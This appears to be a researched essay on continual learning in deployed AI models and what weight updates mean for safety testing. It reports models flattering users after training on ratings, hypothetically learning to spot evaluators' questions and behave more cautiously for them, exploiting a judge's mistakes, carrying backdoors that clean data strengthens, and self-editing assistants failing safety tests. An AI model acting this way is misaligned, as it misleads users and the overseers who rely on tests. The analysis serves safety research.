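Cursor's loop therefore learns from real-world use but doesn't supply the company-specific knowledge that Patel thinks most jobs require. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. It also expects feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but someone who returns after several hours judges a finished piece of work, which gives less frequent but clearer feedback.

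It is uncertain whether Cursor still trains Composer this way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes harder simulated tasks and a new way to give feedback on single steps, but does not mention live training. By July 8, Cursor had removed Composer 1.5 from its documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the two companies now build Grok models together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes how that model was trained and does not mention live updates either.

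### Live retraining elsewhere

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has a similar loop for an agent that answers merchants' questions about their stores. When a merchant asks, for example, which products are almost out of stock, the agent writes a database query, runs it and explains the result. It handles up to 2,000 requests a minute.

Shopify uses a language model as a judge to score anonymised conversations against written criteria, rather than using merchants' reactions directly as rewards. To check that the criteria are clear, Shopify has two experts separately score 25 random conversations, and rewrites the criteria if the two agree little more often than chance. When the judge gives a conversation a low score, several other models criticise it, and another combines their criticisms into a hint. The system then replays the conversation with the hint. If the judge approves the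 new version, it becomes training data. If not, human experts correct it.

Every day, Shopify trains a smaller model to imitate the repaired conversations and then applies GRPO, with the judge's scores as rewards. It includes old conversations to limit forgetting. The company estimates that handling this traffic with a leading general model would cost $27 million a year, compared with about $1 million for its own model. It also reports better quality, but the same judge supplies the rewards and measures quality, so the model could improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Shopify recommends checking the judge against the results of earlier A/B tests, which should catch some of these mistakes.

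Other companies can buy this kind of retraining. The start-up Trajectory, which launched in May 2026, trains open models on records of how people use a customer's product. One customer is Decagon, which makes AI agents for customer support. When an agent can't help someone return a product and a human has to take over, Trajectory uses the failure to train a new model, as often as every week. WIRED's *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* notes that critics might not call this true continual learning, because the models don't change between updates. Trajectory hopes to eventually update them after every interaction. For now, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, customers choose which data to include, and each update has to pass their tests and approval process.

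The evidence for other language products is weaker. Greylock's *RL in Real Life*, published by the investment firm, names Cognition alongside Cursor as an early user of live reinforcement learning for code suggestions, but gives few details. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, an article on a retailer's blog, xAI's Grok 4.20 learned from real use every week after its release in February 2026. This would be the most important case because Grok is a general chatbot, but the article relies on Elon Musk's posts. It also describes the second beta, released two weeks after the first, as five targeted improvements, which could equally be ordinary development.

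Recommendation systems have also adopted the method. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a deployed video recommender with reinforcement learning on users' feedback. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. The report casts doubt on the view in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) that Cursor Tab was the first successful use of live reinforcement learning to improve a service, though Tab may still have been the first prominent case for a language model.

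### When users reward the wrong thing

The best-known warning about learning from the public dates from March 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to pick up the style of young Americans by talking to them on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users tell Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but didn't explain in detail how Tay learned, so the episode is better evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot than that live training is bound to fail.

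OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved no such attack. The company finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

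OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated their effect, so we don't know by how much. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

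Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user results. A test that measures users' approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that their approval helped to cause. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the A/B results are good.

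Meta found a similar problem in an experiment with its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

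In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. The models' tone became more positive and bubbly, while their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and a model trained with too much weight on hearts learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals.

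Hearts carried some useful information. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts after release. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to return the following week. But neither finding shows that the chatbot gave those users good advice.

### From one model's conversations to the next

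GPT-4o learned to flatter people when OpenAI trained a new version partly on users' ratings. OpenAI released that version with fixed weights, so it didn't keep learning as people used it. Companies can also use conversations in other ways to train a new version. OpenAI used only the users' requests for InstructGPT, and Shopify uses conversations to find failures to correct.

The delay between use and any improvement depends on how often a company releases new weights. The table compares some recent intervals.

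| Product | Time between versions |
|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer, with live training | As little as 5 hours |
| Decagon's support model | As little as 1 week |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 (July to August 2026) | 5 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (September to November 2026) | About 10 weeks |
| GPT-4o's major updates in ChatGPT (May 2024 to April 2025) | About 10 weeks on average |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (June to September 2026) | 12 weeks |

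A model updated every five hours could have gone through about 400 updates in the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But a short interval between named models doesn't mean the newer one learned from users. SpaceXAI and Cursor used Grok 4.5 to write new worked examples for Grok 4.6, so some of what Grok 4.6 learned came from its predecessor's output rather than its predecessor's interactions with customers.

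A company's terms determine whose conversations it can train on, and by late 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had different terms for consumers and businesses. OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned this off, but by default it did not train on data from its business products or its API. That autumn, Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their new chats. It keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years. The new terms did not cover its commercial customers. Google could use conversations from the consumer Gemini app if the user left activity saving on, but it promised Workspace business customers that it would not train its general models on their data without permission.

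By default, correcting a supplier letter through an employer's account does not affect the next model's weights, but making the same correction through a personal account might. Even with permission to use the conversation, the company still has to select it for training.

Whether Cursor can train on a user's data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor may train on users' code, prompts and actions in the editor when the setting is off, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026). Its terms rule out training on customer data when the setting is on. The rival editor Zed does not train on users' data unless they opt in, which they can do for a single conversation by rating a response.

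## What do fixed weights mean for safety testing?

Before a major release, developers and government testers check whether a model will help with weapons, write malicious code or ignore its safety rules. Their results apply to the public service only if it runs the checkpoint they tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a blog post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a government safety institute that receives model M, tests it and reports on it before the developer deploys it. If the weights then change with use, people will soon be using M′, M″ and later versions that the institute has never tested.

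### How a test result goes out of date

The post's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. The post then describes how six months of use might change it.

CodeBot can become less safe and harder to test without any attacker being involved. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously. Later tests would then make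 it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but the second resembles what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. The third can also affect a model with fixed weights, since it may learn to recognise tests before its release.

Cursor tests each checkpoint before deploying it, so the post's assumption that updates reach users untested does not hold for every live system. But a five-hour cycle suits automated tests much better than manual probing by experts. The post accepts that the leading models do not yet learn continually at scale.

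If deployed models do start to keep learning, safeguards other than testing would weaken too. A model's published documentation would describe a version that no longer exists. After an accident, investigators would have to work out whether the original training or later learning caused it. Auditors would need continuing access to the weights and the training data.

### Harmless updates can weaken safety training

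The argument assumes that a model can forget its safety training as it forgets other things. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained the models for one pass through ordinary instruction datasets meant only to make the models more useful. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst score.

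| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0 | 18.8 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally damaged safety more, which is a bad sign for any system that learns quickly from a few messages. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000.

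Those models are old, but newer work describes the same problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning itself can weaken alignment, even when the data isn't malicious. It also points out that the usual remedies for forgetting, such as replay, aim to preserve the tasks a model has learned, not its alignment. A model trained with one of these methods can therefore do well on tests of forgetting and still refuse fewer harmful requests than before.

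The size of the effect is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the training setup produced surprisingly different safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. The choice of benchmark or judge can change the conclusion. Qi and colleagues' increases are large and appear in all five comparisons, so noise probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, but the exact figures are less reliable.

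Noise in test results is a bigger problem for a model that changes often. On a test with 330 prompts, a rise of one percentage point means three or four more harmful answers, which could easily be chance. Twenty such rises in a row would increase the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 25.5%. A developer that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one might never notice the increase, so it also has to compare each one with the version that passed the full evaluation.

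### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

Some updates contain data that somebody has planted. This poisoned data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is in the input. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each paired with an instruction that explicitly asked for it. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves normally without it. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and counted its misaligned answers at the worst point in each training run.

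| Training data | Misaligned answers when the instruction is present |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7% |
| Poisoned and clean examples | 15.7% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time, so a standard safety test would have found almost nothing. In a harmless version of the experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German. The model never answered in German after training on the poisoned examples alone, but after training on the same examples plus 100,000 clean ones, it did so for 72% of prompts containing the cue, although no training example contained a German word. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

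Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the cue and the task always occur together, so either could predict the behaviour. Clean examples of a similar task, which lack both the cue and the behaviour, show that the behaviour goes with the cue.

Checking a batch of data by itself, or testing a model trained only on that batch, can therefore miss effects that appear when the batch is combined with others. This matters for companies that train on users' conversations, because outsiders write part of the data. However, the experiments used small models and purpose-built data. They also mixed the poisoned and clean examples in one training run, so they don't show what happens when the clean data arrives in a later update. A model with fixed weights can also contain a backdoor, but testers can keep searching the same weights for months.

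### Testing a model that keeps changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several replacements for a one-time evaluation, and admits that none is fully developed. Regulators could require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and order a new evaluation if it drifts too far. The size of the change in the weights may be a poor measure of that distance, because it doesn't show which behaviour has changed. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more relevant, but it would have to account for noise in safety scores and cover many kinds of use. Harmless fine-tuning shifts safety unevenly across languages, according to research cited in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), so a test in one language could miss damage in another.

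Developers could also log what the model learned from each update. Given Clarke and colleagues' results, investigators would need to study the logged data together, not only one update at a time. Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the network and new learning in a separate part, although, according to the post, current models have no such division.

Regulators could also monitor a model continuously instead of approving it once. According to the post, the model might then learn from the tests and become better at passing them. A developer can leave its own tests out of the training data, but outside testers who use the public product would need the developer to exclude theirs too.

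The post's most ambitious idea is to check inside the network after each update that the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. That could reveal damage before it affects behaviour, and might take less work than trying thousands of prompts. But current methods for finding such mechanisms are designed for a fixed model, and researchers would need reliable ways to track the mechanisms through millions of updates.

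### Learning without changing the released file

Liu, Lu and colleagues argue in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside approval, all of which refer to one exact file. Ordinary retraining produces a different file, so the company has to start again.

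Their method relies on rounding. To save space, many released models store each weight as one of only 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. If the nearest available values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, everything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell, and let each weight move only within its cell:

w = ŵ + m · tanh(z)

Here ŵ is the stored value, m is slightly less than the distance to the nearer edge of the cell, and training adjusts z. Since tanh(z) lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave the cell. If ŵ is 0.5, m is about 0.05 and z is 0.7, the weight becomes about 0.53, which still rounds to 0.5. The update is stored in a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

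In tests on published models, this narrow space was enough to teach 83–99% of a set of real facts. Each update uses some of the space. If each one leaves 80% of what was there before it, about 11% remains after ten. The developer can restore the space by rounding the updated weights to new codes, but that produces a new file that needs its own certification. A series of six tasks on a model with 8 billion weights included two such roundings, and each changed about a third of the codes. The model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task, but it learned new tasks less and less well.

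The paper makes its case in eight linked steps. It does not settle the last, which is whether a developer can repeat this cycle of learning and renewal without limit. Over nine renewals in one sequence, the scales grew by a third and showed no sign of levelling off.

The updated model still needs safety testing, because users get the stored weights plus the update, and nobody certified that combination. Even random movements within the cells, which left every code intact, raised the model's perplexity on unrelated text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 28.5 to 34.1. Liu and colleagues say that certification does not transfer to the updated model, and that a harmful update made this way is as harmful as any other. Like an ordinary LoRA adapter in a separate file, their method leaves the original weights untouched, which is useful for reliably undoing a bad update. It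 adds a limit on how far each weight can move and a way to check that limit.

### What can change when the weights don't

A model with fixed weights can also behave differently from how it did in testing. If an agent keeps notes and tools, testers examine its weights together with the notes and tools it starts with. After months of use, the weights are the same, but the notes and tools may have changed.

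*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each assistant first did ordinary tasks for a fictional user and revised itself in response to feedback. The researchers then prevented it from changing itself and gave it new tasks that tested its safety. The assistants failed 316 of 720 tests, while paired assistants that had never changed themselves failed none. One assistant had written a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default.

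These numbers exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks on which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one didn't. Across all the tasks they tried, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24%). These rates also come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. But self-editing did make failures more common, even though the weights didn't change and there was no attacker.

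The Oxford post treats notes as a much easier problem, since people can delete a harmful one. That helps once somebody has found the fault, but it doesn't make the original test result valid for an assistant that has rewritten its instructions.

A long conversation can change a model's behaviour even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might point a distressed user to a crisis line at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A test that used only short conversations would miss this failure.

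Fixed weights also keep a model's faults in place until the next version, although a developer can change the system prompt or add filters in the meantime. In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger when a user felt invincible after two nights without sleep, and that it was working on an update to GPT-5. Two months later, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an updated model and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. In May 2026 OpenAI was still announcing improvements for risks that emerge gradually. Rules that slow every update would also delay the updates that make a model safer.

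### When an update triggers new obligations

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing ...", according to the California Legislature's analysis. The requirement is already in effect, and National Law Review reports that it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

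The rule works well for named releases a few months apart. For frequent small updates, its effect depends on what "substantially" means. The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A company could reasonably consider each five-hour update too small to need one, even if hundreds of them together produced a very different model. A sensible framework would measure the total change since the last report.

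Other duties recur at set intervals. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists a review of the framework at least once a year. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

An assistant that rewrites its own notes and tools fits the rule even less well. Its weights stay the same, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the model, even if it behaves very differently.

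## Does a general AI need to keep learning after deployment?

Developers could avoid many of these testing problems by never updating a model's weights after deployment. Whether that would hold them back depends on whether a model with fixed weights could be a general AI, meaning one that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks it couldn't. But Lambert expects better use of context to have the same practical effect as continual learning.

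### Goals and surprises

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel asked what language models lack. Sutton answered that they learn what a person would say in a given situation, when they should learn what will happen.

To improve during normal use, a system has to be able to tell whether its last action was right. Sutton thinks this requires a goal, and that next-token prediction isn't one because the prediction doesn't influence the token. A chess program can learn that a move was bad by losing the game, but a chatbot has no such measure of its answers, so it has nothing to learn from. Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton agreed that it would produce an answer, but said the model would not change if the user then replied differently.

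This is true of the weights but not of behaviour, since an agent that receives an error message usually tries something else. Pretraining also teaches a model more about consequences than Sutton suggests. A program's log contains both a command and the error it caused, so a model that learns to predict logs learns something about what commands do. These are the consequences of other people's actions, but reinforcement learning on practice tasks gives the model a goal and lets it learn from the consequences of its own actions. That training stops before release.

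Sutton treats mathematics as a special case because its rules are known. A system can therefore have the goal of finding a proof and work out what follows from each step, but it has to learn how the physical world behaves.

Patel also asked why experience couldn't build on a language model. Sutton sees no objection in principle, but says that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to others whose methods learn for themselves. Patel answered in an October episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because imitation gives a model a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Patel, since it began by imitating human text and then improved greatly through its own attempts. Sutton could still be right that a system without that start would eventually go further,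 but nobody has built one that comes close.

### The big world and Oak Lab

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. They explain their reasons in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis". The world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. So an agent can only roughly approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves to another part, or that part changes, it has to learn again. Simulations don't remove this need, because people have to build and correct them. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Before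 anyone could generate useful training data for it, experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly.

The hypothesis is a good argument for taking in new information, but it doesn't show that the information has to go into the weights. Javed answers with the case of people who lose the internal sense of how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A note telling them to do this would hardly be enough. The example is more convincing for robots than for office assistants, which seldom have to relearn a basic skill. Transformer quotes the researcher Shibhansh Dohare, who says that many academics have robots in mind when they discuss continual learning, while people who post about AI online mostly think of language models.

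Javed doesn't object to pretraining or post-training, only to ending the learning there. He accepts that Cursor's Tab and Composer learn continually, but considers them inefficient because the data from a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data in the batch.

Oak Lab's remedy for catastrophic forgetting has two parts. Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the system also learns:

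θ_i ← θ_i − η_i ∂L/∂θ_i

Most weights would have tiny learning rates, so a new example would barely change them. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights and retain the useful ones.

The earlier toy model of supplier payments, a + b · f, shows why it would need both. It has to raise its domestic prediction (f = 0) from 1 to 2 and leave its foreign prediction (f = 1) at 2. A tiny learning rate for a protects the foreign prediction but prevents the model from learning the domestic one, which depends only on a. Suppose that the system happens to add a unit that is active only for domestic suppliers, with weight c:

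prediction = a + b · f + c · (1 − f)

If a barely changes and c can change freely, training raises c from 0 to 1, and both predictions become 2. In a real network, the system would have to come across such a unit by chance and work out which weights to hold fixed.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with these methods, but has not yet shown this for a large language model. The published work on adding random units, by Dohare, Sutton and others, mainly addressed loss of plasticity, not forgetting. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* describes an early test of the learning rates. In that test, Oak Lab's algorithm picked out a real pattern from a noisy stream of data, while ordinary gradient descent also fit the noise.

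In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton describes the full design, an agent that picks out features of its experience, sets itself the task of bringing each one about, learns how, and plans with what it has learned. Oak Lab wants to run such an agent with a trillion weights on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says current memory chips make this impossible, but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Javed also doubts that existing models could adopt the method, because a model has to learn its learning rates from the start of training. Early versions would perform worse than current products, which Javed thinks will deter the large companies.

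### The employee who never improves

Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast that use language models to tidy transcripts, find clips and help write essays. He rates the models five out of ten at these jobs. He argues that a new human editor might start no better but would notice what the audience likes and improve, whereas the model starts from the same point every day.

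Patel compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel concludes that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

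Patel's essay also contains a counterexample, in which he co-writes an essay with a model and rewrites its first few paragraphs. The model then begins to make good suggestions, but loses this sense of his style when the session ends. Mowshowitz replied that Patel could save a set of such rewrites and include them in the input every time. Mowshowitz also suggests adding a comment in code to explain why an optimisation is there, so that a programming agent doesn't undo it after its program has summarised the conversation. Both remedies are sensible for things that someone can write down or show by example. They would help less with an editor's judgement about which moment of a two-hour interview will interest people, because the editor may be unable to explain that judgement.

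In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that reinforcement learning differs in kind from learning on the job. He argues that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that a training program could do the same. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each example. He also doubts that the lack of on-the-job learning is what limits most uses. In his view, when a model fails at a programming task that takes a person three hours, it is usually because the model is confused or a poor agent.

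Greenblatt adds a calculation that makes human-like learning seem further off. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and expects training runs of 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes. If models learned as efficiently as people with the same amount of computation, such a run would already produce something vastly superhuman. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

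### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model can't pick up the ability to learn by training on the writing of people who learn. He imagines a network that learns the video game *Breakout* over a million rounds of reinforcement learning, starting from random moves. A second network trains to predict the first one's moves at every stage. The developers then freeze the second network and ask it to keep playing as the first one would.

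To do this well, the second network, whose own weights are fixed, would have to work out how millions of updates would change another network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this. Byrnes argues that for a real network, the only practical way to find out what a large learning process produces is to run it.

By this argument, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of introductory category theory, but not as they would be after years spent creating a field that its training data doesn't contain. Byrnes also argues that no set of notes could replace the 20 years of learning it would take a 15-year-old to become a world expert.

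Byrnes's claim is narrower than it may appear, since he doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or can't become superintelligent. A developer could add a program that gathers experience and updates the weights, but then the learning would come from that program and not from imitation. Current models aren't pure imitators, because they have already been trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Byrnes also accepts that in-context learning can reproduce the effect of a few weight updates, so the dispute is about how much weight updating it can replace. He is confident that a model couldn't understand, criticise and build on a radically new science from a textbook in its input. This is hard to test, because almost any real textbook resembles something in the training data.

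### Better context instead of new weights

Lambert, replying to Patel in Interconnects, calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that people judge models on work for which they have supplied very little context, since hardly anyone has put all the relevant records of their job into a form that a model can read. A model estimated that everything on Lambert's own blog would come to about 500,000 tokens, which already fits in some context windows, but he had never tried supplying it all. Lambert expects systems of several models with good retrieval to become indistinguishable in practice from ones that learn continually. He also thinks people should stop demanding that these systems learn as humans do, just as aircraft designers stopped trying to build a bird.

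An example in MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) shows how much context management can matter. The standard test program for an ARC benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from the input. When the program kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the model's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. An observer might easily have concluded from the lower score that the model couldn't learn.

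Supporters of "prosaic continual learning" have a more detailed plan. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which stay in its input permanently, and longer documentation, which it can look up. If a context window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 remain for memories. With ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of memories from each, this space lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

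The next model then receives the notes and compresses them. Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, so at 1,000 tokens per task, the notes would have run out of space about five weeks before its release. The supporters consider that rate pessimistic, and at 100 tokens per task the space would last more than a year.

They also suggest how to train the skill. A model completes a task and writes notes. Fresh copies of the model are given the notes and attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward depends on all the results, with a penalty for length, so the model learns what to write and when to ignore it. This could reduce the harm that notes did in some series of *Continual Learning Bench*. But the supporters concede that under their plan a model becomes more intelligent only when its developer releases a new version. The plan addresses Patel's complaint about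 lost preferences better than it addresses Byrnes's objection.

Mowshowitz's economic claim doesn't depend on this plan. Transformer quotes his view that models stuck near mid-2025 levels without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". Companies would redesign work around what models do well instead of waiting for one that can replace an employee. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes supports his claim for software, the field where Patel also expected text summaries to work best. But newer and better models wrote most of that code, so it doesn't show what the 2025 models would have achieved. Even if he is right, a technology can transform the economy without being generally intelligent, as electricity did.

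### The forecasts so far

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. He gave no date for solving it, but Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

With less than four weeks of the year left, that has not happened in the models Anthropic sells, whose weights are still fixed. A looser reading of "satisfying" might include better notes, since Fable 5 uses its memory files much better than earlier models did. But the best system in *Continual Learning Exam* still failed more than half of its assignments. Transformer also reports a stricter standard from Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. He would require a system to gather its own training data from new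 experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb the result without losing old knowledge. No public product does all of this, though Anthropic might have something better that it hasn't released.

| Forecast | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas: a satisfying solution in 2026 | Anthropic's released models still have fixed weights |
| Lambert: better context management in 2026 | Largely correct |
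| Lambert: in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation, around 2027 | Open |
| Kokotajlo: 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel: 50% chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Open |

In another reply below Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said he expects AI to speed up research so much that methods that might otherwise arrive in 2032 will come years earlier. In the scenario, developers add a training run every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day in March 2026, though only for programming.

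### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution that its AI agents found in September. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, while its energy stays finite.

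According to The Decoder, Sutton had argued in June that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. The proof refutes that as a general claim. A separate model took 17 hours to convert the finished proof into the proof-checking language Lean, so the agents must have judged many of their own ideas before that final check. The proof is still consistent with Sutton's exemption for mathematics, because the agents never had to learn how real water behaves.

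The weights in use did change during the run. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 when it launched the agents on September 1, and it switched them to a further trained version when one became available. OpenAI does not say whether the training data included the agents' work on the problem. If it didn't, the change in weights did not come from that work.

OpenAI does describe learning outside the weights. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems and gave them this solution. It also used its Codex program to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, and the work on the problem produced roughly 130 billion tokens. If that group wrote all of them, each agent wrote about 13 million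 on average, far more than the million that current Claude models can take in at once. The agents therefore probably relied on messages and summaries, much as Lambert would expect. But the whole effort took only 88 hours, and people decided which problem to pursue and when to share results.

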